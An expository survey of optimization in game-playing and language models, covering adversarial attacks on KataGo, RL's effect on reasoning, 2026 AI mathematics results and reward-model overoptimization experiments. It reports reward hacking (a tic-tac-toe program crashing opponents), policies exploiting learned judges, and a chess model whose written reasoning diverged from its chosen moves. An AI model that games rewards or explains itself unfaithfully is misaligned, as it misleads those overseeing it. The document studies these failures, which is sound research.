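Even the best of these networks can miss moves that a very short search would find. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate in one move, which a program would find by trying every legal move. BT4 gives the checkmate a probability of 28.8%, and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game.

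### When the value estimate is wrong

The rules of chess define a win exactly, but a search usually stops before the game ends and relies on the network's estimate of the position's value, which is a proxy for the result. Choosing the move with the highest estimate then favours moves that the network overrates. If 20 moves are equally good and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen move will be overrated by nearly 0.19 on average.

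AlphaZero can correct such errors. The search checks the opponent's replies and averages many estimates, so a single mistake usually has little effect. If the program still gets into a bad position and loses, the network learns from the loss. But learning from losses corrects errors only in positions that come up in the program's own games.

More search also may not help if the estimate is wrong about a whole class of positions. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defence that the attacker can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated its advantage at +7, although +3 means roughly a 99% chance of winning. Its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's network, without any search, put the probability of a draw at 76%. A program that misjudges fortresses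 may steer towards them and miss real chances to win.

Search can also do harm when the value estimate is perfect. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied cases in which a program makes worse decisions the more it searches. They invented games in which every position is a win for one of the two players. When the winning player is to move, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

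Suppose there are always two moves to choose from and the critical rate is 1, so only one of them is right. Right after the program's move, the good choice leaves it in a winning position and the bad choice in a losing one. If both players then move at random, their mistakes narrow the difference. One move later, 100% of the positions that follow the good choice are wins for the program, compared with 50% for the bad choice. Four moves after that, the figures are 69% and 66%. Most positions in a large tree are near the bottom, so as the tree grows, a search that explores evenly and averages every position it visits gets worse at distinguishing the two choices.

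The program therefore fails because it gives too much weight to lines of play that good players would avoid, which can happen even if the proxy has no errors. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments, more search made decisions worse in every setting they tried with a critical rate of 1. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

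In many real chess positions, nearly every move is a mistake. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that the critical rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions they sampled. But real programs rely on a good policy to steer the search away from obvious mistakes, and earlier research found this kind of failure only in parts of chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether Monte Carlo tree search suffers from it in real games. The ratings of KataGo and Braun's system rose with every increase in search, so the failure can't be common enough in those systems to outweigh the benefits of more search.

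### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Training a program only on games against itself may never expose its worst mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in KataGo by training other networks, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary led KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won because strict computer rules counted stones that human players would usually agree to remove as dead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

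The second adversary won by capturing stones. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was nearly too late to save it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

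KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues retrained it, and it won 47% of games against the improved network running 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested new adversaries against later KataGo networks. The adversaries won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 simulations per move, and 56% against the May 2024 network with 65,536.

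Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, which made attacks harder but not impossible. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

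Replacing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small patches, so one might expect them to struggle with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program instead, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types and reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. This is a real improvement, but Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed adversary is easy and that the difficulty is in withstanding one trained against the new defence.

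They think self-play is a likely cause. KataGo's opponent in training was always equally strong and judged positions the same way, so their games were unlikely to expose that both misjudged rings of stones.

### Overoptimization or lack of robustness

KataGo's failure resembles overoptimization but may not be an example of it. Its designers wanted it to beat any opponent, and they trained it to beat copies of itself. It became very good at that but still lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

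But KataGo loses less often when it optimizes harder by searching more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overoptimization were the problem. The adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 simulations per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Longer training doesn't clearly make things worse either, because each version of KataGo seems to have had blind spots of its own. The adversary that beat the latest version did poorly against a much earlier one, while another adversary could beat the early version but did poorly against the later one.

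KataGo's losses look like an ordinary lack of robustness. It misjudges positions that were rare in its training, and its own search isn't specifically directed toward them. The adversary's training is, because the adversary earns its reward by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges.

The comparison with overoptimization is closer when a developer trains a policy to score well with a learned judge. The judge is in KataGo's position and the policy is in the adversary's, because the policy gets a higher reward when the judge overrates its output. KataGo was superhuman on average, but an adversary that used a fraction of KataGo's computation learned to beat it reliably. A judge's high average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate while a policy trains against it.

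### Winning by crashing the opponent

Byrnes's example of the tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponent is a plainer case of reward hacking. Five in a row is an exact win condition, but a program that crashed also lost. The winning program made legal moves so far away that an opponent would run out of memory trying to store a board large enough to include them.

AlphaZero can't win this way. Braun's version chooses from a list of 1,880 chess moves, with the illegal ones removed, and its search simulates only the board. No move on the list affects the opponent's computer. In the tic-tac-toe contest, the opponent's computer memory was part of the environment, even though the designers hadn't thought of it as part of the game.

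An exact win condition is not enough to prevent reward hacking. A short list of actions and a simulator that contains only the game also protect AlphaZero. Selection by results was enough for the tic-tac-toe program to find the loophole, without understanding computers or planning an attack, because ordinary moves could reach it.

### Search that stays close to human play

The AlphaZero cycle doesn't keep a program's moves close to human ones. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, which predicted only 35–43% of professionals' moves. A network trained to imitate professionals predicted 57.8%.

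Jacob and colleagues then combined imitation with a little search. They took networks trained on human games and ran 50 simulations per move, using the networks' own probabilities and value estimates. This kind of search approximately finds the policy π that maximizes:

average Q under π − λ × KL(τ ‖ π)

Here τ is the human imitator's policy, and λ sets how closely the search follows it. For N simulations, λ is approximately c/√N, where c is the constant that multiplies the network's probabilities in the search formula (1.5 in Braun's system). A larger c therefore keeps play closer to the imitator and gives less weight to the search's estimates of who will win.

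The researchers played 1,000 games at each setting against the imitator without search, and separately measured how often each version predicted the moves people made:

| c | Chess: score against imitator | Chess: human moves predicted | Go: score against imitator | Go: human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
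| 1 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

With c = 2, search made the programs much stronger and better at predicting human moves. The scores stayed above 85% when both sides played at a lower temperature. Some optimization made the imitators more human-like, presumably because people look ahead too. Search improved predictions more for stronger players, and the improvement tended to grow when they had more time to think. For players rated around 1900, it was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games. With c = 0.5, the programs were stronger still, but they predicted human moves less well than the plain imitators.

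These programs were probably not superhuman. A score of 88% corresponds to an advantage of about 350 Elo points, but the chess imitator was hundreds of points weaker than the players it copied, so the search may have done little more than make up the difference. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people. A program that played far better than any human would have to play differently from humans, at least where humans make mistakes.

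The pull towards human play is also weaker than it may seem. If c is fixed, running 100 times as many simulations makes λ ten times smaller, so a developer who only adds search will get a program closer to AlphaZero. Like other KL penalties, this one limits only an average, so raising a one-in-a-million move to a probability of 50% adds only about 0.7 nats of divergence. Predicting the usual human move more often doesn't show that a program is safe in rare situations.

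The approach may be more useful in games that involve cooperation. Jacob and colleagues adapted it to a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which players can't send messages and have to decide whom to support by watching one another's moves. Their program predicted human moves as well as a program trained to imitate people, and played substantially better.

### What board games leave out

Board games show that optimization can take a system beyond human knowledge of a subject. But AlphaZero had unusual advantages. It could simulate the consequences of any move perfectly and correct its estimates using the exact result of each game. A program that runs a company has no such simulator, may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and can't go back and try a different one. The success of search in chess doesn't show how well search will work under those conditions.

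Games are also poor evidence that optimization is safe. Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero can't affect anything beyond the board, so its good behaviour doesn't show what the same training would produce in a system that could send emails or spend money.

The failures of Go programs may generalize to other settings more than their successes do. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to build a robust system. The programs are far better than people on average, and an attacker can choose only from the legal moves on each turn. If robustness is hard to achieve even there, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Developers could also keep updating a system while people attack it, which these experiments didn't allow.

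When a game-playing system also explains its moves, its explanations may not match its choices. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to reason in writing before answering chess questions, and used a chess engine to help score its answers. When they first taught the model to name the single best move, reinforcement learning made it perform well, but its written reasoning no longer matched the moves it chose. A model first taught whole sequences of good moves performed about as well, and its reasoning did match. Because the reward was for good answers, a model could earn it with an explanation that had little to do with its choice.

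## What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning models

AlphaZero starts from random weights, so all of its skill comes from optimization. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, start from a base model that has already learned much mathematics and programming from people. Developers then train it with verifier-driven RL, which makes it much better at both. RL may give the model new abilities, or it may only make existing ones reliable. If it only makes them reliable, a developer could get similar results by sampling many answers from the base model and checking them, which would keep the system much closer to an imitator.

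### Success in k attempts

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With k = 1,000, it is what the model could achieve if it had 1,000 attempts at each problem and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k of these samples, chosen at random, include a correct one:

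pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

One model can be more accurate than another on a single attempt and still solve fewer problems at large k, when each problem gets many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. RL makes it favor a method that works only on the first problem, so its success rate rises to 90% on the first and falls to 0.01% on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 2% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the RL model almost certainly solves the first and has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second. The RL model's pass@256 is therefore 51%, compared with 99% for the base model.

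### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, against RL-trained versions of the same models. The test used six sets of mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts (k) at each problem. The RL versions were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same trend.

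The researchers also found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at least once. Its RL version solved 19 at least once, all of which the base model had also solved.

In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its progress:

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
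|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but hardly improved on new ones, and the share of new problems the model could solve at all fell by more than 4 percentage points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what its RL version can do. But the RL models' losses to the base model at large k were small and did not always occur. When they compared six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six exceeded it on the easier MATH500 problems.

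Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k. By imitating a stronger model, it could learn methods that its own attempts would rarely have produced.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess every number equally often, but with enough attempts they can reach the right one by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the base model's reasoning on six very hard AIME problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of them.

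Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When they counted only answers, the base model caught up given enough attempts, as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts per problem. On easier problems the base model could also find correctly reasoned solutions, and on Minerva the RL model showed no improvement.

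This result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that read each solution several times. The judge may accept the RL model's reasoning more readily because that reasoning resembles its own. Wen and colleagues inspected examples by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They also found gains in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with both models allowed up to 1,024 attempts. That starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison shows what RL added to a distilled model rather than a base model.

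Rewarding only the final answer can still improve the reasoning. GRPO, the RL method behind many of these models, samples a group of attempts at each problem. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, a correct answer scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 5%. Sound attempts then score +1.50 on average and flawed ones −0.46, so training favours sound reasoning.

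In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that RL creates ability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, their base model never succeeded however often they sampled it, while the RL model succeeded every time. But their graphs stop at k = 256, and on other tasks they too found that RL reduced pass@k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports wide leads for RL versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it stops at k = 16, which is too few samples for most base models to catch up.

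Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 120 AIME problems:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

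The base models catch up again, but these scores depend only on the final answers, so some of the successes at k = 256 may be guesses. The models that these groups compared are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies' models may behave differently.

### Twenty steps in a row

Byrnes responds to results like those in *ProRL* with a hypothetical example. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare for any experiment to observe. If RL raises the success rate to 95% a step, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. A researcher would see complete failure before training and frequent success afterwards, although the base model could already get each step right some of the time.

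Byrnes doesn't count this as a new solution. He is right if "ability" means the set of ideas a model can come up with. But a person who hits each note of a sonata 10% of the time can't play the sonata, and someone who needs the problem solved cares only that one model can solve it and the other can't. Pass@k can't show which description fits a given case. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate could be one in 10,000, one in 10²⁰ or zero.

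The arithmetic may also explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. With the same success rates per step, the base model solves a three-step problem once in 1,000 attempts, which gives it a 64% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. Its chance of solving a five-step problem within 1,024 attempts is only 1%, while the RL model solves one on its first attempt 77% of the time. The same training would therefore seem to improve reliability on short problems and to add a new ability on long ones.

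Yue and colleagues offer further evidence that the RL model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text easily, and found that the base model predicted the RL model's answers to two AIME problems at least as easily as most of its own. This test can't detect the kind of change in the 20-step example. If the base model gives ten options equal probability at every step, the one correct path is as predictable as each wrong one.

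RL can't learn a 20-step problem from a base model that never solves it, because every attempt gets the same reward of zero. It has to start with easier problems. A model that gets 10% of steps right solves a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Once it gets 50% of steps right, it solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and at 80% it solves the 20-step problem about once in 87. This works only if the skill learned on short problems carries over to long ones.

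Best-of-n sampling can replace RL training when the base model succeeds fairly often. With a reliable checker, 1,000 samples will usually solve a problem that the base model solves once in a few hundred attempts. The KL divergence from the base model is at most 5.9 nats, and no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under that model. But the developer needs the checker for every new question, whereas a model trained with RL can answer without one.

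On the 20-step problem, a developer sampling from the base model would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ samples to match the RL model's 36% success rate, which would take 1.4 million years at a million samples a second. If a program could check each step separately, the developer would need only about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. For long problems, the practical options are therefore training and a search that can recognize partial progress. Training also removes any guarantee based on staying near the base model, because it makes the correct 20-step answer 3.6 × 10¹⁹ times as likely, and nothing in the method prevents a harmful answer from gaining as much.

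### Sharpening the base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tries to match RL without training or a verifier. Its method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results. This resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of one word at a time.

The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a model starts with "Factor" 40% of the time and then always gives the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "Expand" and then chooses evenly among three solutions, so each has an overall probability of 20%. Sampling at the equivalent temperature, τ = 0.25, favours "Expand" because it is the more likely first word, so the model gives the "Factor" solution only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers raises this to 84%, because the "Factor" solution is twice as likely as any of the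 others.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. It keeps a less probable rewrite only some of the time. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block. On the MATH500 problems, the method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

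These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. Sharpening's lead over RL in programming is also weak evidence in its favor, because the RL model had trained only on mathematics. The same RL training lowered another model's programming score, that of Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so RL was a very weak baseline there. But in mathematics, sharpening came within 4 points of RL without using a reward. Its answers were also more varied than the RL model's, and its pass@k on MATH500 was higher for every k above 1.

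Sharpening helps less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved three base models by 2 to 4 points on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 13.8% with sharpening and 13.3% when it chose the most likely token at each step, compared with 22.9% after RL. Long answers also caused problems for the sampler, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

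A better sampler may help. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original wastes effort rewriting passages where the model has no real doubt, so they concentrate on the uncertain points. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster method that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. But every sampler still needs the correct answer to be among the most likely already. In the 20-step example, where every path is equally likely, sharpening would do nothing.

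Sharpening shares the safety advantages of low temperature, since it makes rare answers rarer and involves no checker to fool.

### Which decisions change

RL changes few of the tokens a model chooses. Zhang and colleagues generated text by sampling from Qwen3-4B, but used its RL version's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. About 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, yet accuracy on AIME rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

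Part of the gain came from starting with the word "Alright". The RL model nearly always does this, and making the base model do it raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Copying the RL model's habit of stopping to reconsider was much less successful, because the benefit depends on when the model does it. The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

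The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the RL model is less likely to be, which suggests that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues found is avoidable.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it reason that way. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when and how strongly to apply each direction.

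For four models trained by RL, this recovered an average of about 76% of the improvement over the base model while changing internal activity at only 5–12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues also tested choosing the type of reasoning at random in two RL models, which reduced the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

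That conclusion fits simple problems better than hard ones. For the 32-billion-parameter RL model, the method recovered 94% of the gain on school mathematics but only 60% on MATH500. The missing 40% could be new skill or something the method failed to capture. In both experiments, the base model also had constant help from a model that RL had already trained. Learning when to check, go back or try something else is also a substantial achievement, since that knowledge may be a large part of what makes a good mathematician.

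### A few bits per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues on more theoretical grounds that RL can't teach a model very much. For most of pretraining, each token in the data gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In verifier-driven RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result gives it at most 1 bit. Pretraining could have supplied 30,000 bits over the same number of tokens. On tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million to one.

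The result of an attempt supplies the maximum of one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it supplies just 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. Byrnes uses the same reasoning to estimate that even if RL used half of all training computation, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information. He takes this as one reason to think that language models still get most of their ability from imitation.

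Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and that much of what it learns in pretraining is useless, such as the exact wording of a message board comment. A developer can also supply more bits by rewarding partial success. Critics of Byrnes add that a few bits can matter more than all the rest. A habit of checking doubtful steps takes little information to describe but can affect every answer, while knowing which pastry a certain bakery sells has almost no effect on what a model can do.

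AlphaZero shows that the amount of outside information a system receives doesn't limit its ability. The rules of Go are short, and self-play adds no outside information except some random numbers, yet AlphaZero reached superhuman play by computing from these. It did get better feedback than a typical language model, because it learned from its searches as well as from the results of its games.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* finds a similar puzzle in training on human preferences. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. Yet a small summarizing model improved more when trained on a reward model's rankings of new samples than when trained directly on the preferences. Judged by GPT-4o, its summaries beat human-written ones 56% of the time with the reward model and 50% without it. The paper proposes that judging outputs well is simpler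 to learn than writing them well, and that having a reward model narrows the search for a model that writes well.

The information argument is more convincing about the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining teaches models about thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, while each bit of reward concerns the task being trained. Ord therefore expects RL to take models far beyond human ability in the areas where companies train them, and to improve them less elsewhere.

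### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematics is one of those areas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried, or roughly 9%. The model received only one prompt for most of the problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Retraction Watch reported that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

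Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

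In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes the counterexamples as spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main result.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has such a model. This internal model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof.

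These results are superhuman by a clear standard, because the models were the first to answer some questions that experts had worked on for decades. An AI that began by imitating people can therefore go beyond what people know about a well-defined problem. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model limits its RL version, because a base model can give some probability to a proof that nobody has written.

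We can't tell from these results how much RL contributed. For that, we would need to know how often the base model finds the same proofs, and nobody outside the companies can sample from it. The single prompts show that people did little to guide the model through most of the 4,000 problems, but they don't show how much the system searched, because one prompt can start a very long chain of thought or thousands of parallel attempts. We also don't know from the public record how long the RL lasted, what it rewarded or how much computation each proof took. The Lean version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the proof itself, which suggests that the models found the argument without Lean checking every step, though other checks may have guided them.

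Simple sampling from a much weaker model would probably not have been enough, because a long proof needs even more reliable steps than the 20-step problem does. That reliability could come from RL, a much better base model, or a search that checked intermediate results. RL and search both involve optimization, and OpenAI has used RL for its reasoning models since o1 in 2024, so optimization very probably contributed. Nobody has shown that a base model could produce such proofs without optimization.

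## Experiments on optimizing a learned reward

A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but no program can verify that a summary is useful or an apology is tactful. For such tasks, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then optimize a language model against it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. Researchers can vary its size and training data to measure how far they can optimize against a proxy before the answers get worse.

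### A large model in place of people

Human ratings at every stage of such an experiment would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. OpenAI had built this model, which had 6 billion parameters, to predict human preferences. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it chose the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and optimized a language model against each one. In most experiments, the language model had 1.2 billion parameters and had learned to imitate human-written answers.

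On average, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Individual questions were less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers as the number of samples, n, increased:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
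| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which was the proxy's top-scoring answer at n = 10, but by n = 30 its top-scoring answer was something that stirs liquid. The gold model also makes mistakes, and it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how much a small model disagrees with a larger one, not how much either disagrees with people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and add that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy would agree with a gold model more than with people.

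### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the average curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. For best-of-n sampling:

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner.

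The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples and gives a gain of 1.25. Best-of-16 achieves 79% of that gain. The gain falls slowly at first after the peak, and 60,000 samples still give 93% of the maximum. With these constants, the answers would become worse than the starting model's only past 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, far more than a developer could afford.

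Reinforcement learning doesn't have that limit, because it can move further from the starting model without drawing more samples for each answer. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at about 20 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

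The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen, although it extends the range only modestly.

Independent random noise in the proxy would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so it can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers so long that adding length doesn't improve them, or even makes them worse.

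### Larger proxies, more data and fresh labels

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Their β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

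Gao and colleagues also tried a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of the usual 1.2 billion. It started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In this comparison, a more capable model didn't exploit the proxy any faster. But they tested only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their smooth curves may not hold for models that can.

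A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, which depended only on that distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

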